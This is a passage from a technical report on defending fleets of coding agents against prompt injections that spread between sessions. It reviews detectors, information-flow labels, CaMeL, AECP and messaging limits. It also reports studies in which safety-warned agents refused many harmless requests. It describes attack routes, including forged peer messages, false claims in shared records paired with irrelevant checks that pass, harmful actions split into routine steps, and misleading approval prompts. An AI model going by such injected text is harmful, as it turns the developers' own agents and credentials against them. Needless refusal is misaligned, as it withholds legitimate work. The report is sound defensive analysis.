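The main experiments used text from outside services, not messages between coding sessions. But a peer's message has the same structure: a label from the harness and text from another model. A compromised session could try to make one message look like two, with the second appearing to come from the user or a more trusted session. To guard against this, Claude-mesh converts special characters in a message before adding its label. Similar conversion didn't protect the models in the JSON tests, so it may not be enough here.

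A forged message can't override the harness's own rules, so the damage is limited to what the receiving agent may do without asking for approval, which can be a great deal in auto mode.

Another control checks which text led the model to act. In *What Guides the Agent?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on a model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the output. When the agent is about to use a tool, the detector looks for a passage that guided the choice. A separate rule then blocks the action if the source of that passage lacks the authority for it.

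On two existing sets of attacks, this method caught 93.4% of the unauthorised actions and wrongly flagged 6.7% of the legitimate ones. A busy coding agent uses tools hundreds of times a day, so that rate of false alarms would be a serious nuisance. The method also needs access to the model's internals, so Anthropic and OpenAI could run it on their own models but their customers couldn't. For peer messages, it would also need a record of the original source, which the harness's label doesn't provide.

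### Safety instructions and false memories

A simpler defence is to warn agents about malicious messages in advance. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, measured how well this works and whether it makes agents less cooperative. They simulated a chemistry laboratory with seven agents, including a project manager and an agent that controlled a robot. After the agents had started their normal work, one received an instruction to make the laboratory mix chemicals that would explode. The attack counted as successful if any agent told the robot to mix them.

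The researchers compared four defences, which they gave to every agent:

- A passive instruction told agents to beware of suspicious messages.
- An active instruction told them to work against the spread of such messages as well.
- A passive "vaccine" was a false memory in which the agent had received a malicious request and refused it.
- An active vaccine was a false memory in which the agent had refused and also warned its colleagues.

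The false memories didn't mention explosions. One concerned a request to post the laboratory's microscope to an outside address.

The researchers measured cooperation by giving agents unusual but harmless requests and counting how many the agents followed. The table shows the published averages across models.

| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests followed |
| :-- | --: | --: |
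| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instruction | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The instructions roughly halved the number of explosions, but agents then refused many harmless requests. The drop in compliance was largest for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. With the active instruction, it prevented every explosion but followed only 16.7% of harmless requests, down from 91.7%. In a coding fleet, an agent that suspicious would probably ignore many useful reports from its peers.

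The vaccines avoided this loss, which does not fit well with the paper's general claim that the defences tend to reduce collaboration. The active vaccine had the best safety result, but its lead over the instructions is within the margin of error. Its main advantage is that it gave similar protection without making agents refuse ordinary work. This is probably because an example helps the model recognise a bad request, while a general warning makes it treat anything unfamiliar as suspect.

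No defence worked for every model. GPT-3.5 Turbo caused more explosions with either instruction than with none, and GPT-4o mini failed in half of its runs with or without the passive vaccine. Each combination of model and defence had only 36 runs, based on 12 attack messages. The researchers describe their attacks as simple and say the results might differ for software teams.

The active vaccine also creates a risk by encouraging agents to send warnings. The warnings contained the attack in the laboratory, but an attacker could exploit this behavior with a false alarm, as Microsoft Research did when it started a smear campaign among its agents.

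In more recent tests by Choi and colleagues, a GPT-5.2 agent with no added warning resisted almost all the ordinary injections and still completed 86.5% of its normal tasks. Strong resistance to known attacks therefore no longer seems to require refusing most unusual requests. However, the tests did not include a version of GPT-5.2 without the safety training, so it is unknown how much, if at all, that training reduces the agent's performance on normal tasks.

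Against forged data, the trade-off was as severe as before. Strict tracking stopped every attack, but the agent could complete only slightly more than a third of its tasks. The tasks were also designed for a single agent. A defence that preserves performance on them could still make an agent worse at working with peers, for example by leading it to ignore a peer's correct report.

### What human approval can stop

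A permission prompt works best when the action itself looks wrong. A developer who sees a documentation session trying to upload a key file can refuse without knowing anything about the message that caused it.

If nobody is there to answer, the permission prompt also stops the chain at that agent. A setting that Anthropic added on 6 November 2026 immediately denies actions that would need approval and lets the session continue with other work. This suits a fleet that runs overnight, because otherwise a session would either wait until morning for an answer or act without asking.

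But approval protects only against actions that trigger a prompt, and scripts that the developer has already allowed don't. On 9 November, Anthropic also removed the prompt for tools used by mods, which are add-ons that Claude can write for Claude Code during a session. This applies even if the developer has set a rule to ask first. Rules that forbid an action outright still apply, so a developer who wants to be certain that an action is blocked should forbid it.

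When an approval prompt does appear, the user may not have the information to judge it. Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, asked users to confirm a click without telling them which element it would click or why. Choi and colleagues used this to get a click on a purchase button approved. The coding agents displayed their reasoning alongside the request, but they cited a maintainer's fix that didn't exist. Reading that explanation carefully would have given a developer more reason to approve.

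Automatic warnings can mislead people in the same way. The checking model referred 14 forged-data attacks to a human but gave the correct reason for only one. A person who looked into any of the other 13 warnings would have found the stated concern baseless and might well have let the action proceed.

A related weakness is that the dialog for held messages shows the developer only a preview, but approval gives the model the whole text, so a harmful request can come after a harmless first line. Since 30 October, Anthropic has applied a stricter rule to the list of recently blocked actions in Claude Code, where developers can't approve an action unless they can read it in full. The same rule would make sense for held messages.

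Approval fatigue makes all of this worse. If 12 sessions each asked one developer for permission ten times an hour, the developer would face a decision every 30 seconds. Nearly all the requests would be legitimate, so the developer would learn that approving is almost always right. The AI Now Institute raised this objection to frequent prompts, and it is persuasive, though it is unclear how quickly people supervising coding agents become careless. Developers would probably pay more attention to prompts that were fewer and reserved for more serious actions.

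An attacker can also split a harmful action into steps that each look routine. A peer might first ask the deployment session to add a script to the repository, then to list it among the release checks, and later to run those checks. The developer sees three ordinary requests, perhaps hours apart, and the last one doesn't mention the script. To catch the attack, they would have to open the script and find out who first proposed it. Choi and colleagues similarly point out that in code review, a developer could detect the forged record by checking the change outside the agent, but would then be doing the work they had delegated.

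## Changing what agents can send each other

Most controls on a receiving agent deal with messages already written. A developer can also limit what agents can send. AECP, the protocol that Xue and colleagues tested against malicious code changes, replaces free text with records that the harness can partly check. Information-flow control leaves the text unchanged but marks where it came from. Cruder measures remove the connection between two agents.

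### Records in place of messages

Xue and colleagues designed AECP, the Artifact-Exclusive Communication Protocol, mainly to make teams of coding agents work better. They had a model label the logs of a team that used free-form messages on 104 tasks. The agents spent 26.8% of their tokens exploring code that a teammate had already explored, and 22.2% redoing work because their modules didn't fit together. A message about either problem helps only if the receiver later connects it with the right piece of code.

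AECP's workers can't message each other. They share findings through a knowledge artifact, which has four parts:

a = ⟨c, s, e, z⟩

Here c is a claim in plain language, s is its scope (the code it applies to), e is an optional executable check, and z is the result that the harness records for the check. For example, a worker might record that the function `getUserProfile` returns nothing for a user who doesn't exist. When another worker opens the file containing this function, the harness returns the claim along with the file.

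The harness runs the check before it shares the claim. If the check contradicts the claim, the harness rejects the artifact. If the check runs and doesn't contradict the claim, the harness marks the claim as checked. If the worker attached no check, or the check couldn't start properly, the harness marks the claim as unchecked and shares it anyway. A worker can later flag a claim as doubtful, which makes the harness rerun the check. In one set of runs, the harness used these checks to reject 14% of the findings that workers tried to publish.

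A contract artifact lists what one module must provide to the others, such as its function names, their inputs and the form of their results. The harness turns the contract into placeholder code, so other workers can build on the module before it exists. When the module's owner submits the real code, the harness compares it with the contract without running it. For example, it rejects the submission if the contract lists an attribute called `errors` and the code creates only `_problems`. The harness rejected 16% of submissions in the same runs. If a worker revises a contract, every worker that has registered a dependence on the changed part must read the new version before finishing.

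Xue and colleagues compared AECP with other arrangements on three benchmarks in which agents build a software library from a written description. Averaged over five models, AECP's test pass rate was 28.2% higher in relative terms than that of a team using free-form messages, and AECP took 16.5% less time. AECP's average score was 0.521 out of 1, which implies about 0.41 for the free-form team, a difference of 11 percentage points.

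A single agent scored 0.471, which was better than the team that could talk freely. Developers may therefore lose less than they expect by giving up free-form messages. But AECP also added the automatic delivery of findings and the comparison with contracts, and the researchers didn't report results for a team that had both these additions and free-form messages. The gain may come entirely from the additions. AECP also used 46% more tokens than the single agent, which did best on the easy tasks in one benchmark.

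The protocol suits a job that a leader can divide into modules in advance. Separate sessions working on unrelated jobs have no such plan, and some of what they need to tell each other isn't a promise about code. For example, one session may need to tell another that the security team has withdrawn a key. It would have to put that in a knowledge artifact, where the claim is still free text.

### What a compromised worker could put in a record

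AECP got a perfect result in the security test only because it has no message channel, so an attacker would use the records instead. The compromised worker could publish a claim that other modules fail unless they skip a validation step, link it to a folder that everyone uses, and attach no check. The harness would deliver the claim, marked as unchecked, to workers that opened files in that folder. It shortens each claim to 280 characters on delivery, which is enough for a one-sentence instruction.

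Attaching a check to a claim might not expose the attack. The harness allows only simple checks, such as importing a module, calling a function or looking for an attribute. These can confirm that a function has a certain option but not that the option is safe. The published rules also don't require a check to test the claim it's attached to. A compromised worker could pair a false claim with an irrelevant check that passes, and the harness would treat the claim as verified.

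Contracts leave less room for persuasion, but they have a similar gap. The harness compares the form of the code with the contract, so a validation function that accepts everything passes if its inputs and outputs have the right form. A worker could also add a hidden option to a function and declare it in its own module's contract. The code would then match the contract, and the workers that depend on that function would have to read the revised version.

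Where claims appear may also make them more persuasive. In the *CARI* experiments, agents followed malicious text far more often when it was in an error message returned after their own action than when it was in a document. AECP inserts claims into the result of opening a file, which is also a response to the agent's own action, though less pressing than an error. Nobody seems to have tested how workers respond to malicious claims in file results.

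A stricter version of AECP could refuse to deliver unchecked claims. In the runs with published figures, unchecked claims made up 29% of deliveries but only 12% of the findings that workers used, so dropping them would lose fairly little useful information. It would also force an attacker to write a check that passes. The harness keeps records in one store and notes who wrote each one, so after an attack a developer can find everything a compromised worker published more easily than by searching several sessions' conversations.

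### Marks that stay with the text

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and restricts what a program may do with data that carries each label. Here, the harness would label text from a stranger as untrusted and keep that label on anything an agent derived from it. If T(x) is the set of labels on x, a text y that an agent writes after reading x₁ to xₙ gets

T(y) = T(x₁) ∪ … ∪ T(xₙ)

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), a paper on privacy, applies this principle to summaries and paraphrases, which inherit the restrictions of every source they draw on. The harness keeps the label outside the text, so rewording the text can't remove the label, even if it removes every sign of the stranger.

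In the earlier example, the documentation session's message about the required check would arrive marked as partly derived from an outside contributor. The deployment session could still read it, but when its model tried to run the script with the deployment credentials, the harness would block the command or ask the developer for permission. The prompt could name the contributor, which ordinary permission prompts don't do.

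Willison's dual-LLM pattern is a simple way to enforce such a separation. As *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes it, the pattern splits an agent into one model that can use tools but never sees untrusted text and another that reads untrusted text but has no tools. The first model can pass on the second's output by reference, for example as "the address from that email", without reading it. An instruction hidden in the email therefore never reaches a model that could carry it out.

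*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea in a system called CaMeL. CaMeL derives the plan from the user's request before any outside text arrives, so that text can fill in a value, such as a date, but can't add a step. CaMeL also tracks where each value came from and checks it before a tool uses it.

*ATrust* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) tests CaMeL and several later defences on two prompt injection benchmarks. AgentDojo has 97 tasks in areas such as banking and travel. AgentDyn has 60 longer tasks, including some on GitHub, and its outside sources often contain honest instructions that the agent has to follow. The table gives the results for agents using GPT-4o under attack.

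| Defence | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attacks succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks succeeded |
| :-- | --: | --: | --: | --: |
| None | 61.3% | 46.7% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| CaMeL | 33.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DRIFT | 62.0% | 1.7% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| AuthGraph | 58.0% | 1.0% | 47.0% | 2.0% |
| ATrust | 66.8% | 1.2% | 61.1% | 4.4% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no AgentDyn tasks, because a plan fixed in advance can't respond to instructions the agent discovers while working. Messages between coding agents pose the same problem, since a peer usually writes to change what the receiver does next. AgentDyn is therefore probably the better guide to how much work a fleet could no longer complete under such a strict design.

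CaMeL still reduces task completion with a newer model, but there are fewer successful attacks for it to prevent. With Kimi-K2.5 on AgentDojo, 8.3% of attacks succeeded without a defence. CaMeL reduced that to zero but cut the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 90.1% to 43.5%. Zhang and Lu were promoting a rival defence, so CaMeL might have performed better if its developers had run the test.

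The later defences complete more tasks partly because they rely on more than the user's request. DRIFT also considers which tools the agent has already used. ATrust uses a small trained model to split each tool result into pieces and pass on only those the task needs. This gives up CaMeL's strict separation, because the small model can make mistakes. With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDyn, ATrust let 3.6% of the original attacks through. The rate rose to 8.3% when an automated search improved the attacks, and to 12.1% when the researchers added a sentence claiming the sources were trustworthy and useful.

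ATrust also relies on malicious instructions being unrelated to the task. In the AECP test, the malicious changes looked like compatibility requirements for the library the team was building, so a filter that keeps whatever is relevant might well keep them.

### Labels across several agents

These benchmarks test one agent at a time. Dai, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *SafeFlow*, carry labels across a group of agents, and an agent's explanation can't remove a label. In their example, one agent reads a file that contains an access token, another rewrites the text, and a third emails it to an outsider. Each step looks reasonable by itself. SafeFlow holds the email until it has assembled the whole path, then discards the email because a credential would leave the system. It releases a risky action only if the task needs the action and the target is authorised.

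Across four benchmarks, SafeFlow cut the average attack success rate from 69.3% to 12.7%. The agents completed 89% to 92% of harmless tasks, compared with 94% to 97% without it. When Dai and colleagues rewrote the harmful requests with four standard methods for getting past safety training, between 19% and 32% succeeded. A language model assigns the first labels, so the fixed rules can't act on a danger it misses. Many of the tests began with a harmful request from the user, so the 12.7% figure doesn't estimate how often malicious messages from a peer would succeed.

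A fleet of coding agents would need labels on everything the agents share. Claude Code sends only plain text between separate sessions, so the sending harness would have to attach the labels and the receiving harness would have to enforce them. Labels written in the text would not work, because the sending model could omit or change them. Files would need labels too, so that if a session that has read a stranger's issue edits a shared module, the next session to open the module inherits the label.

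Labels can also spread much faster than an attack. A malicious instruction stops spreading when an agent ignores it, but a label passes to every agent that reads the message. In a fleet of 12 sessions that write to each other often, one issue filed by a stranger could label all 12 within a few exchanges, even if no agent has done anything wrong. Researchers call this build-up label creep. If labeled sessions can't run sensitive commands, the fleet stops working.

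Several methods can slow the spread. A short-lived subagent can read the issue and return only an answer too narrow to hold an instruction, such as a number or a choice from a fixed list. In the system from *Language-Based Agent Control*, the main agent also avoids untrusted data, and a subagent can use tools until the data it has read rules them out. A person can also read the source and clear the label. Each method loses some information or takes some of the developer's time.

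Accepted contributions are harder to deal with. In the example, somebody had already accepted the contributor's paragraph into the project's official notes without reading it closely. If acceptance clears the label, the message to the deployment session arrives unmarked and the attack works as before. If the label stays, nearly all the code in a large open-source project is marked permanently. A developer could compromise, for instance by clearing the label only after a named reviewer has approved the exact text, but then the protection depends on how carefully that person reads.

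### What a signature adds

Security guidance on messages between agents emphasises proving who sent them. OWASP (2025), which publishes lists of common security risks, includes "Insecure Inter-Agent Communication" as ASI07 in its top ten for AI agents. Its announcement describes the risk this way: "Spoofed inter-agent messages misdirected entire clusters." The announcement gives examples of incidents for some other risks but none for this one. Cascading failures, where false signals pass through automated systems with growing effect, are a separate entry.

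A digital signature is a good defense against spoofing. The sender uses a private key to compute a code from the message, and the receiver checks it with the matching public key. According to AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP01 Encrypt and sign inter-agent messages*, this protects a message even while it waits in a queue, where encrypting the connection no longer helps. AWS adds that the signature remains valid however many hops the message makes.

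Those hops carry an unchanged message between computers. When a coding agent rewrites a message for the next agent, it creates a new message with a new signature. The third agent can verify that the second wrote it, but the signature contains nothing about the first agent or the stranger's issue.

Other summaries of ASI07 cover more than spoofing. Palo Alto Networks includes a lack of "semantic validation", meaning a check on the request a message contains. SecureFlag, a training company, recommends signing messages, but also checking them for hidden instructions and treating natural language as untrusted even when it comes from an internal agent.

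Signatures would be more useful combined with labels. If the harness signed each message together with the labels on its sources, a receiver on another machine could detect a missing or altered label. The harness would have to keep the key where the model and its commands can't use it, or a compromised agent could sign a clean label for itself. On a single computer, where the operating system already keeps other users out of Claude Code's message channel, signatures alone add little.

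### Cutting the connections

A developer who can't check the content of messages can still limit where they go. A cascade requires four conditions: arrival, action, relay and persistence. The table shows which of these each measure prevents.

| Measure | Condition it breaks | Useful work it prevents |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Fewer permitted links | Arrival at sessions without a link | Warnings to a session that nobody expected to be affected |
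| Separate containers or machines | Arrival in other groups, and persistence there if the groups share no files | Quick coordination and shared edits between groups |
| Narrow credentials | Action, where it needs access that the session lacks | Jobs that need several systems in one session |
| Approval before a message leaves the machine | Arrival on other machines | Unattended work across machines |
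| Stopping all messages | Arrival and relay by message | Every warning, answer and status report between agents |

Fewer links lower the reproduction number. In the earlier fleet of 12, a 20% chance per message gave a reproduction number of 2.2. If the developer divides the fleet into three groups of four with no links between groups, the number falls to 0.6, and an attack can't spread by message beyond the four sessions in its group.

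Claude Code doesn't let a developer set messaging permissions for each pair of sessions. The rule that blocks sending can't be limited to particular recipients, and the setting for incoming messages applies to all senders. The closest alternative is to block sending in sessions that read strangers' text and block receiving in sessions that hold credentials. A session reading bug reports then can't message the payments session about a serious bug, so the developer has to pass the report on.

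Containers can separate groups of agents. Separate machines do so less reliably, because Claude Code can send messages between machines when both sessions use Remote Control. Neither helps much if all the groups work on the same repository, because agents can pick up an injected instruction from test code or the project's standing instructions without receiving a message.

Narrow credentials limit an attack's damage more than its spread. A documentation session that can't reach the company's servers can't hand over their contents. It can still forward the instruction to a session that has access, just as some agents in *AgentWorm* spread the attack without carrying out the harmful action. The deployment session also still needs its credentials. The developer can restrict them to one project or one server, but this requires more sessions and more hand-offs between them.

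Anthropic's Claude Code has a setting, `isolatePeerMachines`, that makes it ask the developer before sending a message to a session on another machine, even in the mode that skips ordinary permission prompts. If any settings file turns this on, no other file can turn it off, so a compromised agent can't undo it in the developer's personal settings by editing the project's settings. It doesn't cover messages between sessions on the same machine, where many developers run the whole fleet.

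Finally, a developer who suspects a cascade needs a way to stop all messages at once. In Claude Code, this requires denying every session the tools for listing and messaging agents, and setting every session to refuse incoming messages. An administrator can do both for a whole organisation. When sessions start refusing messages, Claude Code also drops any it was holding for approval.

The developer still has to stop the sessions. Blocking the messaging tool also cuts off subagents and teammates, so a developer whose fleet depends on teams could instead leave the tool available and set every session to refuse messages. That should stop messages between separate sessions and keep the teams working, but an injected instruction could still spread within a team.
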